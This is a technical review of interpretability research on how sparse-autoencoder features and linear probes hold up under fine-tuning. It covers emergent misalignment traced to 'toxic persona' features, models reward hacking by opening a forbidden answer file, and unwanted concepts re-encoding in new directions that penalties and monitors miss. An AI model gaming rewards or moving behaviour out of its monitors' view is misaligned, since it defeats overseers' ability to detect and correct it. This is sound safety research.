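
Researchers often call whatever a dictionary of features fails to explain its "dark matter", but they measure it in different ways. Shi and colleagues collected four published results, which come to the following when stated as the part left unexplained:

| Model | Measure | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | Variance of the activations | At most 35% |
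| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Variance of the activations | 18.6% plus a term that shrinks as the dictionary grows |
| An 18-layer model | Influence of the input on the output that passes through the residual | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts without a satisfying explanation | About three quarters |

The 39% figure comes from graphs that trace how strongly features affect one another and the output on a given prompt. With an older type of dictionary of the same size, the figure was 63%. Some of that improvement may be due to shorter paths through the graph, which are less likely to reach the residual. The figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on the researchers' own judgment of which explanations were satisfying. The four results are shares of different things, so averaging or ranking them makes no sense.

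### Large residuals without effect, small ones with it

Suppose an activation has two independent components, a with variance 100 and b with variance 1, and the model's output is 10·b. An SAE that reconstructs a perfectly and omits b explains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%, but loses everything that determines the output. Reconstructing only b would preserve the output exactly while explaining about 1% of the variance.

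Real models come close to both cases. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues found that the highest-variance direction at one point in a model had no functional effect after the first token. An ordinary SAE still had 593 entries for that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output had two.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines the opposite case by looking for the part of an activation that affects what a model is ready to say. The method measures how small changes to an activation at some layer change the final layer, then averages this over a thousand prompts to get one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Shi and colleagues report that the best 16 of these directions typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of a concept's vector. But when they swapped this small component for another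 concept's, that concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else instead. Nobody seems to have replicated this independently, and the experiment didn't test whether an SAE would miss the small component.

When Engels and colleagues added the linear or the nonlinear part of the residual back to an SAE's reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. This result is an average over ordinary text, so rare behavior hardly affects it. The size of a residual may therefore be a fair guide to how much it matters overall but a poor guide to whether it carries a particular behavior.

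Even finding a feature's exact direction doesn't show what the model uses it for. In the survey's grading of claims about features, three kinds of test address effects on behavior:

- Replace the activation with its reconstruction and check whether the model still behaves the same way.
- Remove or change a feature and check whether the behavior changes as expected.
- Use the explanation to predict the results of interventions that played no part in fitting it.

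The survey also describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed the residual from a circuit made of SAE features. Performance fell severely when they removed the residuals of activations passed between layers, and less when they removed those inside attention and MLP layers. Other circuit methods keep the residual as an extra term so that the explanation matches the model exactly on a given prompt. That match is not evidence that the labeled features account for the behavior, because the extra term may account for it.

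### Missing features, missing labels and missed cases

A dictionary can lack a concept entirely. O'Neill and colleagues note that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million entries had features for only about 60% of them. The gaps are probably worst for rare concepts. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,200 entries on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, two SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. Other designs found up to 43%. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions, which is a problem for monitoring unwanted behavior that rarely appears in its training text.

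In other cases the dictionary has an entry for a concept but nobody has labeled the entry, perhaps because its examples make no sense. Makelov and colleagues, also covered in the survey, found that GPT-2's SAE features split one simple fact, which of two positions a name occupies, across at least ten entries. Each responded to a small set of prompts with no obvious common theme. An unlabeled entry adds nothing to the residual, but a verifier can still let it vary freely, like h3.

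People find patterns easily, so a label doesn't show that a feature is meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of sentences that scored highest along different directions in BERT, an early language model from Google. The annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

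A label can also be right about every case in which a feature responds and still miss other cases. The "starts with S" feature that ignores the word "short" is an example of what researchers call absorption, and a small calculation shows why training can favor it. Let w₁ and w₂ be orthogonal unit vectors for "harmful request" and "request to forge a document", and suppose that the second concept never occurs without the first. A forgery request then has the activation h = w₁ + w₂, and any other harmful request has h = w₁. An SAE could have one entry for each direction, in which case a forgery request activates both and the sparsity penalty is 2. Alternatively, it could compute

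z₁ = ReLU(h·(w₁ − w₂)) and z₂ = ReLU(h·w₂),

and rebuild the activation as z₁w₁ + z₂(w₁ + w₂). For a forgery request, z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, so the reconstruction is still exact but the penalty is only 1. For other harmful requests, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, as before. This doesn't prove that the best possible SAE always behaves this way, but Chanin and colleagues found the effect in trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the entry for "short", the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the other letters, while no other entry changed it by more than 0.5. Across many SAEs, absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with the size and sparsity of the dictionary. A larger dictionary may therefore contain more concepts and still have more labels that miss cases, although the measurements cover only first-letter spelling.

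If h1 in the earlier guarantee, "if h1 ≥ 0.5, then h2 ≥ h1", is the value z₁, then h1 is 0 for every forgery request. The condition is never met on these requests, so the guarantee is true but doesn't constrain h2 on them. The residual is also zero, so measuring what the SAE leaves out wouldn't reveal the problem. A linear probe in the direction w₁ would, because its output is still 1 on every forgery request.

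## What ordinary fine-tuning does to labeled features

In most further training, the objective doesn't include the labeled features, so any damage to them is a side effect. Training can change what a feature responds to (its meaning), how often and how strongly it responds (its activity), or what later layers do with it (its link to the output). For example, a change in activity may make the guarantee "if h1 ≥ 0.5, then h2 ≥ h1" false, which rechecking would reveal. A change in meaning can leave the guarantee true of features that no longer track harm or refusal. A change in the link to the output leaves it true but useless, as when h3 began to count toward compliance.

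### Old dictionaries on new models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs trained on a base model still work on the chat model made from it. They used six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs with 65,536 entries at three depths. Switching from pretraining text to conversations raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. Overall, the base-model SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on the chat models.

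This could mean that fine-tuning hardly changed the activations. To check, Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through both models and selected the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of tokens depending on the layer. The old SAEs still reconstructed the chat activations on these tokens, with an error 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was only 0.1 to 0.5. Since each SAE allows 100 active features per token, the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing features, so their activity changes while the dictionary still fits. However, any two activations this far apart would probably share fewer features, so the low overlap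 is weak evidence by itself.

Their case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more convincing. They ranked the SAE's features by how much more strongly each responded to harmful instructions than to harmless ones, in both the base model and the chat model. The two lists of 64 top features had only five in common. They then used each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction and added the result to the chat model's activations on harmless prompts. The chat model refused about half the time with its own list and less than 5% of the time with the base model's list. The SAE therefore had relevant features before chat training, but developers who had picked their "harmful request" features on the base model would mostly have picked the wrong ones. Even the better approximation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captured about 26% of that direction's squared length.

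Dictionaries don't always transfer this well. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, cites work by Kissane and colleagues that applied base models' SAEs to the chat versions of those models. For Mistral 7B, the base model's SAE did almost as well as one trained on the chat version, but for the first Gemma 2B, it reconstructed the chat activations poorly. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that the old dictionary for the image model CLIP "effectively collapses" after standard fine-tuning, but keeps working if training also penalizes changes to the representations.

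Refitting the SAE may not keep the labels accurate either. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which studies models trained on their own output, points out that a refitted dictionary can reconstruct activations well again without any guarantee about how its individual features are organized. People would have to check the meaning of each feature that a proof uses.

### Frozen probes without a penalty

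A probe reads a single direction, so it can fail even when the dictionary as a whole still fits. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often this happens when nobody trains against the probe. Duan trained linear probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, froze them, and tested them after routine updates. Some updates used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of the full weights, to teach the models general instruction following, safer behavior or the removal of private information.

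LoRA training lowered the probes' AUROC by a median of 0.037. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the tests, and in about 14% it ended below 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable probe. Storing the weights with fewer bits hardly affected the probes. Across all types of update, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for probes that detect private information, but in only 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar.

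The information was usually still present. In a check of 42 cases, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. This looks like mild re-encoding without any pressure to re-encode, because the concept remained readable but the old probe's direction measured it less accurately. Duan didn't test whether the models' behavior toward the concept had also changed.

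Tsatsos found much less damage. He trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models from the Llama and Qwen families and applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was distilled from the larger model DeepSeek-R1 by training on its reasoning text. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

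A short calculation shows why such large rotations can do so little harm. Suppose the probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow normal distributions with equal spread, and their means are d′ spreads apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. If the concept's direction rotates by an angle θ, the old probe sees a separation of only d′·cos θ. An AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to d′ = 1.99. A rotation of 30° reduces this to 1.72, which still gives an AUROC of 0.89. On the distilled models, the old probes did even better than the formula predicts, keeping 88–98% of the separation that a newly trained probe could see, compared with a prediction of 82–86%. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's own direction, where it can't affect the score.

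The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs unsafe requests with safe ones in similar words, and Duan used the same prompts for the probes that dropped in only 8% of tests. The amount of change in the model also matters. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that models further trained only by reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to the base models', with cosines of at least 0.9998, so they couldn't be used to test whether a probe survives a real change.

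The share of prompts a probe flags can also change sharply while its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a public successor. In 18 tests on 16 pairs of models, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. In the test with that drop, the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. The largest increase in harmless prompts flagged, from 1.01% to 15.12%, occurred between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B.

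A guarantee with a fixed threshold has the same weakness. If an update lowers h1 by 0.2 on every request, h1 still ranks requests as well as before. But a harmful request that scored 0.6 now scores 0.4, so it no longer meets the condition h1 ≥ 0.5, and the guarantee doesn't require h2 to be high. Shire and Kim could correct the rate of false alarms by resetting their threshold using stored harmless prompts, but changing the threshold in a guarantee requires a new proof.

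None of these measurements covers the link between the features and the model's output. Shire and Kim cite a study of compressed models in which a stable AUROC for harmful requests did not show that the model still refused them. Tsatsos cites work by Nguyen and colleagues showing that how a model computes refusal depends on the training method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism.

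### Unwanted behavior in features that people can find

Research on emergent misalignment connects features to behavior more directly. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

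To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on pretraining data. On 44 prompts, they compared each feature's average value before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features that had risen most. They then added each of these features' directions to the original model's activations and checked for misaligned answers. Ten features had especially strong effects. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

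Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character during pretraining. Turning up an unpleasant one reduces the training error by making bad advice more likely, but it also brings out the rest of that character's behavior. On this account, fine-tuning changed the feature's activity without changing its meaning. The feature was already linked to the output before fine-tuning, since adding its direction to the original model was enough to produce the behavior.

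The feature also became more active before misalignment appeared. Its activity had already risen when 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues knew which behavior they were looking for, but they may have been able to find the relevant features without knowing it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that elicit misalignment, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. They caution that the comparison may be harder after longer and broader training, because the model's representations may change too much for a standard SAE.

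In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. After training on bad medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after good advice. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play became more active, while those for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active. Of 126 features that the researchers chose largely by their labels, 25 could induce misalignment in the aligned models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B induced it in 62% of answers, a higher rate than in any of the fine-tuning runs.

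However, a feature that can cause a behavior may not be the one causing it in the fine-tuned model. How much a feature had risen didn't predict how strongly it could induce misalignment. In Qwen and Gemma 2, turning down the feature that most strongly induced misalignment didn't reliably restore good behavior. Turning certain other features down or up worked. In Llama, for example, turning up a feature for the assistant's description of its role cut misaligned medical answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

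These experiments show unwanted behavior that works through features people can find and label. They would not reveal a feature that first formed during fine-tuning, because the SAEs contain only features from before fine-tuning. The training runs also didn't block or penalize the persona features, so they created no pressure for the behavior to move outside those features.

### How one feature could strengthen another

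Wang and colleagues' explanation leaves open why insecure code should turn up a toxic character. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, suggest that superposition is responsible. Let d_t be the unit direction of the feature that fine-tuning strengthens, such as insecure code, and d_j that of a harmful feature. If fine-tuning changes the activation by Δh = α·d_t, the reading of the harmful feature changes by

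d_j·Δh = α·(d_j·d_t),

which is α times the cosine between the two directions. Nothing in the training data needs to mention the harmful feature.

They tested this idea on five models: Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. In each, they found the SAE features most strongly correlated with insecure code, secure code and toxic text, and computed how close the code features were to the toxic ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine with the closest toxic features was 0.209 for insecure code and 0.047 for secure code. With α = 5, the toxic reading would rise by about 1.05 for insecure code and 0.24 for secure code. In all five models, insecure code was closer to toxicity than secure code, and bad advice was closer than good advice.

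The cosines don't fully explain the number of misaligned outputs, though. Gemma 2 2B produced none before fine-tuning, 97 after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 56 after fine-tuning on secure code, even though the cosine for secure code was less than a quarter as large as for insecure code. Llama had the highest cosine for insecure code (0.303) but produced only 35 misaligned outputs, while gpt-oss produced 81 with a cosine of 0.168.

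Minegishi and colleagues also removed the half of a mixed training set that was closest to the toxic features. This reduced misaligned outputs from 87 to 57, while removing a random half left 84. Filtering with a language model judge left 59. They describe their evidence as mainly correlational, because they haven't moved two features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changes.

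If the account is right, a monitor that reads the harmful feature would detect the rise, since the formula gives exactly the change in the monitor's reading. But at a cosine of 0.209, the part of Δh perpendicular to that feature has √(1 − 0.209²), or about 98%, of the total length. A guarantee about the harmful feature alone doesn't limit the effects of that part.

### No separate region for safety

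If safety depended on its own set of directions in a model's weights, developers could leave those alone and train the rest of the model freely. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such a set in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), using five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, and their candidate "safety subspace" was the set of directions in which the difference was largest. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers.

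Weight changes from harmful training were no more concentrated in the candidate subspace than those from math training. Changes within the subspace had unusually strong effects on math skill as well as harmfulness. In another experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on math data after making 20% of it harmful, then removed the part of the weight change that lay in the subspace. This made the models both less harmful and worse at math. Using weight changes from training only on safe answers led to the same overall result.

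They also compared activations for 5,000 prompts from each of three sets, one of math problems and two of harmful text. For each set, they found the subspace that contained most of the activations' squared length. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the subspace for the math problems.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is not linearly separable in language models, but the activation test can't establish that. The component that matters may hold only a small share of the squared length, as in the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1. The sign of that component could then separate harmful and harmless prompts perfectly even if both have the same main subspace. The test result is therefore compatible with accurate linear probes for harmful requests.

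The weight experiments are more relevant to guarantees. They suggest that ordinary useful training changes a model along many of the same directions as harmful training, so developers probably can't protect a guarantee by freezing a small "safe" region and training only outside it. Ponkshe and colleagues measured subspaces and behavior but didn't follow individual features, so their results don't show whether harmful training changed what the models detected or only how they responded to it.

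### Small changes that comparisons miss

Even when fine-tuning creates or strengthens a direction, comparing the original and fine-tuned models may not reveal it. A crosscoder is an SAE-like network that learns one dictionary for both models. It encodes their respective activations, a and b, as one sparse list of feature values z, then reconstructs a as W_base·z and b as W_ft·z. A feature whose direction is much longer in W_ft than in W_base may be one that fine-tuning introduced or strengthened.

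The crosscoder's training objective gives rare features little weight. If a shared feature is active on one token in ten and a new one on one token in 10,000, with equal strength, leaving out the new feature adds only a thousandth as much error as leaving out the shared one. Since only a limited number of features can be active at a time, the crosscoder tends to use them for what the models have in common.

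Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add the term

‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base)·z_Δ‖²

to the objective, where z_Δ contains only the reserved features. They also train on answers generated by each of the two models, because these answers bring out the effects of fine-tuning. Their tests covered ten fine-tuned models, each with a known implanted behavior such as a false belief, a secret word or emergent misalignment. The new method found directions that influenced the behavior in all ten. An earlier method with designated shared features succeeded in six, and a standard crosscoder with up to 400 active features succeeded in four.

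When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama, no feature stood out, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences. In most cases, the directions it found could also induce the behavior in the original model, which again suggests that fine-tuning had increased the activity of something already present. The effect was weaker in a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Steering that model had inconsistent effects on general prompts and worked better on direct questions about favorite animals.

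In all ten cases, the researchers knew which behavior to look for and could check whether a direction produced it. The standard crosscoder still missed six of the ten, so finding nothing in such a comparison is weak evidence that fine-tuning left a model's behavior unchanged.

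## How a penalized concept moves to a new direction

Ordinary fine-tuning changes labeled features only as a side effect. The pressure to move a concept is more direct when developers penalize its feature, or remove the feature's direction from the activations, while the concept still helps with the task. Training can then lower the task error by encoding the concept again in another direction. Fel and colleagues analyze a network small enough that exact formulas can describe each step.

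### A linear network with one direction removed

The network's input x consists of core features x_c, which it is supposed to use, and one unwanted feature x_u. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and x_u is independent of the core features. An encoder computes z = Wx. After the network has learned to use x_u, the developers find the unit direction a that carries x_u in z and remove it with the projection P = I − aaᵀ. A linear head w makes its prediction from what is left, h = Pz:

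ŷ = wᵀPWx.

Training then continues with P fixed. This is like an extremely strong penalty on the direction a.

Let δ = ŷ − y be the error on one example and E the average over all examples. To reduce the average of δ²/2, gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by

ΔW = −η·(Pw)·E(δx)ᵀ and Δw = −η·PW·E(δx).

Since aᵀP = 0, neither change has a component along a, and the encoder's output carries x_u along a exactly as before. The head doesn't receive that component, which therefore doesn't affect the error and gets no gradient.

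The new encoding appears in the column of W that multiplies x_u, which changes by −η·(Pw)·E(δx_u). Suppose x_u has the coefficient β in the best linear prediction of y. Before the projection, the trained network's errors were uncorrelated with x_u. The projection takes the term βx_u out of the prediction, which adds −βx_u to every error, so E(δx_u) becomes −β. In the first step, the column therefore changes by ηβ·Pw. Pw is the part of the head that survives the projection, and it is also the direction along which the head reads the core features. The head can therefore use the new encoding immediately, and the network's coefficient on x_u rises from 0 to

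wᵀP·(ηβ·Pw) = ηβ‖Pw‖².

The size of this first step depends on how much the concept helps with the task, not on how much of a new encoding already exists. A new encoding can therefore grow from zero. If x_u is useless for the task, β is 0 and no new encoding grows.

For example, let y = 3x_c + 2x_u, with a single core feature. The encoder copies its inputs, so z = (x_c, x_u), and the head is w = (3, 2). Removing a = (0, 1) leaves h = (x_c, 0), so the prediction is 3x_c and the error is −2x_u. Here Pw = (3, 0) and β = 2. With η = 0.01, the first step adds 0.01·2·3 = 0.06 times x_u to the first coordinate of z. The head multiplies this by 3, so the prediction becomes 3x_c + 0.18x_u. After eight steps the coefficient on x_u has passed 1, half its original value, and with enough training it returns to 2. The second coordinate of h stays exactly 0 throughout. A guarantee that this coordinate is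 never active would therefore hold for every input, even though the network uses the concept as much as it did before.

Because the new encoding grows along Pw, it shares a direction with the core features. In Fel and colleagues' simulation, the correlation between x_u and the coordinate that the head reads rose from 0.02 to 0.61. Developers who remove the new direction soon after it forms will also remove part of what the network needs for its task. The encoding and the core features slowly separate over longer training. Repeating the removal very often can push the concept into a nonlinear form.

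The rebuilding takes longer if the core features already predict x_u. Suppose x_u has correlation ρ with some combination of them. The network can then recover part of its lost accuracy by relying more on that combination. In a simplified version with one learning speed μ for all features, the share of the original reliance on x_u that has returned by time t is

1 − ½(e^(−μ(1+ρ)t) + e^(−μ(1−ρ)t)).

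With ρ = 0.95, the slow term decays 39 times more slowly than the fast one. If training stops when the network's extra reliance on the core features peaks, reliance on x_u has returned to 53% of its old level, and only about 2% of the added loss remains. With ρ = 0, reliance on x_u would be at 86% when the loss had recovered that far. A short fine-tuning run may therefore keep some of the benefit of removing a concept, which a long run loses.

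Fel and colleagues extend the analysis to residual networks, in which each block adds its output to a running activation. Every block before the projection receives a gradient that pushes it to rebuild x_u in directions that later layers use. Only the output weights of the last block before the projection have a frozen component along a. Earlier blocks can change in any direction, so a deep network has more ways to rebuild the concept than the two-layer one.

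### Fixed and refreshed directions in an image classifier

The same movement occurred in a classifier of land birds and water birds that Fel and colleagues built on an image model called DINOv2. The background matched the bird in all 2,066 training pictures. They report that ordinary training reached 51.6% worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handles worst.

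The background's direction v was the difference between the mean activations for 64 birds on one background and the same 64 birds on the other. If s is the classifier's score for an activation h, then g = ∇s(h)·v is the score's slope along v. One penalty was g², and another was (g·(h·v))², which also depends on how far h extends along v.

Without a penalty, the background's direction barely moved during training. With a penalty on a fixed v, the background's direction moved away from v under both versions, so the penalty no longer acted on it. Worst-group accuracy still rose, which means the classifier relied less on the background overall, even though the encoder had moved some of that information to where the penalty didn't apply.

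Recomputing v during training lets the penalty follow the concept. With a new v every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. When v was updated only every 5,000 steps, reliance on the background grew back between updates, and accuracy dropped temporarily after each one. In the linear model, reliance grows back because each update again removes a useful signal from the classifier. This restores the correlation between the error and the concept, which drives the encoder to rebuild the concept. Updates therefore have to come before the encoder can rebuild it, and how fast it rebuilds depends on the learning rate and on how much the concept helps.

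Re-encoding also requires an encoder that can change. When Fel and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the layers after it, all seven penalties they tried brought worst-group accuracy above 94%, and the original direction detected the background as well as before. Even with a trainable encoder, when they applied penalties at an intermediate layer and updated v every 100 steps, the original direction still detected the background with an AUROC between 0.98 and 1.0, and worst-group accuracy was 86% to 94%.

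### When the concept is really gone

In other runs with regular updates of v, the background disappeared from the layer instead of moving to a new direction. This happened at the last layer under the penalty (g·(h·v))². Within each class of bird, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged, and neither the original direction nor a newly trained nonlinear probe could identify the background. Since this probe was more powerful than the part of the classifier that reads the layer, Fel and colleagues conclude that the classifier could no longer access the background either. Under the penalty g², the averages stayed apart and the background remained readable.

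The difference comes from the factor h·v. Training can reduce the product g·(h·v) by making the score insensitive to v (g goes to 0) or by making the encoder stop representing the background along v (h·v goes to 0). To see which would happen, Fel and colleagues multiplied the gradient through h·v by a number between 0 and 1. When this multiplier was small, the background stayed readable. Above a critical value, the original probe abruptly stopped detecting it, and a stronger penalty lowered that value.

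### Blocking the features behind emergent misalignment

The bird classifier improved even when its representation moved. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested whether emergent misalignment can return while training holds down the features that caused it.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of wrong financial advice and looked for the responsible features in an SAE with about 131,000 entries at layer 20 of 32. The search had three steps:

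- They compared average feature values in the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts, and kept the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
- They pushed the original model along each feature's direction to see whether misalignment appeared, and pushed the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether it went away. About 80 features passed this test.
- They adjusted the strength of the push for each of these, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and selected the 20 features with the strongest effects.

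They then repeated the fine-tuning from the original model with a penalty on these 20 features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

ReLU(z_new − z_original)²,

where z_new and z_original are its values in the model in training and in a frozen copy of the original. It is zero unless the feature exceeds its original value. For a feature that falls with misalignment, the difference is the other way around. The total objective is the fine-tuning loss plus λ times the average penalty over the tokens of the financial answers.

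After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the original recipe gave misaligned answers on 40% of a separate set of test prompts, up from 0% before fine-tuning. The rate was 21% with λ = 1,000 and 2.8% with λ = 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing layers 21 to 32 worked better, cutting the rate from 38% to 3% with hardly any added incoherence. The model still learned to give wrong financial advice, as intended.

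Penalizing 20 random features had no effect, and penalizing the 20 that had changed most helped only partly. Penalizing the 20 selected features also worked for other training data. Across six subjects, including law, health and insecure code, it cut misalignment by an average of 93% at λ = 13,000, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, however, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. With λ = 3,000, it reached about 32% after two epochs. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features had not become active again on the training data. This is close to what the linear model predicts. Fine-tuning rewards bad advice, so a general tendency toward bad advice probably keeps helping with the task, and further training would keep favoring its return.

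However, a penalty near zero doesn't show that the 20 features were also inactive on the test prompts where the misalignment appeared, because the penalty is an average over financial answers.

### Three explanations for the return

Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, which could all be partly true.

The features may have changed meaning, so that the penalty no longer acted on the mechanism it was chosen for. To check this, they measured the SAE's reconstruction of layer 20 during the longer training and found that it remained good. They treat this as only a light test, and good reconstruction doesn't show that individual features kept their meaning.

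Misalignment returned even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, so changes in those layers are not necessary for it to return. When those layers were trained, they may still have learned to produce the behavior without the blocked features, because the penalty at layer 20 sends them no gradient.

The remaining explanation is that layers 1 to 20 learned to carry the misalignment in other directions at layer 20. To test this, the researchers ran the original model and the model whose misalignment had returned on the same text. For each token that the misaligned model generated, they replaced its layer-20 activation with the original model's, then ran the misaligned model's later layers as usual. Misalignment fell from about 32% to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later layers therefore needed something in the layer-20 activation to produce misalignment. In another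 test, the researchers replaced only the prompt's activations, one layer at a time. Replacing them in earlier layers reduced misalignment more.

These replacements cover the whole activation, so they identify the layer but not the direction. To investigate the direction, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their feature search on the model in which misalignment had returned. They scored each feature by how many percentage points of misalignment it could add to the original model plus how many it could remove from the misaligned one. The 20 best features from the new search averaged 14 points, compared with 24 for the original 20. When they trained again with 100 features drawn from both searches, misalignment stayed lower at every stage than with the original 20.

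Each SAE feature's value depends on the activation through one dot product, so the penalty depends on at most 20 dot products with a 4,096-dimensional activation. The activation can therefore change in at least 4,076 dimensions without affecting any of the 20 feature values, which leaves room for the concept to move. With 100 features, at least 3,996 dimensions remain. Most of these dimensions may be unable to produce misalignment, since a direction affects an answer only if later layers respond to it. But the newly found features show that at least some alternative directions existed.

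The evidence supports relocation within layer 20 better than it supports the other two explanations. It doesn't show that one identified concept moved from one known direction to another, because the new features may represent different tendencies that also lead to bad answers. This distinction makes little difference to someone relying on the 20 features, since the behavior returned either way.

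### Two ways a probe can shape a language model

Fel and colleagues also trained language models against probes, and found that the effect on the probe depends on how its score enters the training. Suppose a model with weights θ writes a text τ with probability π_θ(τ), and a probe on the model's own activations gives that text the score q_θ(τ). The gradient of the average score has two parts:

E[q_θ(τ)·∇log π_θ(τ)] + E[∇q_θ(τ)].

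The log π_θ term makes high-scoring texts less likely, while the ∇q_θ term changes the activations so that the same text scores lower. Developers can leave out the ∇q_θ term by treating the score as a fixed number when they compute the gradient, as they would with any other reward. The activations can still change as a side effect, but training no longer adjusts them specifically to lower the probe's score.

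To compare the two approaches, Fel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game called Countdown. The model reads numbers from a file and has to combine them to reach a target, but it is given only a range that contains the target. A second file contains the answer, but the instructions forbid opening it. The target is always the lowest number in the range, so the model can also earn the full reward honestly by learning that pattern.

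Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions fell to zero. Fel and colleagues then subtracted a score for forbidden file access from the reward. Two versions computed the score from layer 19 of the model in training, one with gradients through the score and one without. A third computed it from a separate frozen model that read the same text. All three nearly eliminated the cheating, and honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. Subtracting a score along a random direction didn't help.

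After the cheating had stopped, Fel and colleagues tested the original probe by running old transcripts, some with forbidden file access, through the trained models. When training used gradients through the score, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes, with 0.5 equal to guessing) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates. Without those gradients, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A new linear probe trained on the updated model reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case, so the concept had moved but not disappeared.

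Models trained with any of the probe-based scores also rarely cheated on chess puzzles, which weren't part of the training. They opened a forbidden solution file in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 30% before any training and 99% after ordinary training on Countdown. On this related task, at least, there was no sign that the cheating had moved to a form that the Countdown measurements missed.

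### Harmful answers and the probes that detect them

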